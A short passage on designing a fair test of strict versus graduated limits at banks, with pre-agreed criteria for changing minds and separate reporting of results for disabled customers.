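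Both sides should say beforehand what result would change their minds. Supporters of strict limits might agree to drop them if the limits stopped no more test agents than the graduated rule did, and opponents might accept them if hardly any more customers left than under the graduated rule. The banks should report results for disabled customers separately, because there may be too few of them to affect the average.
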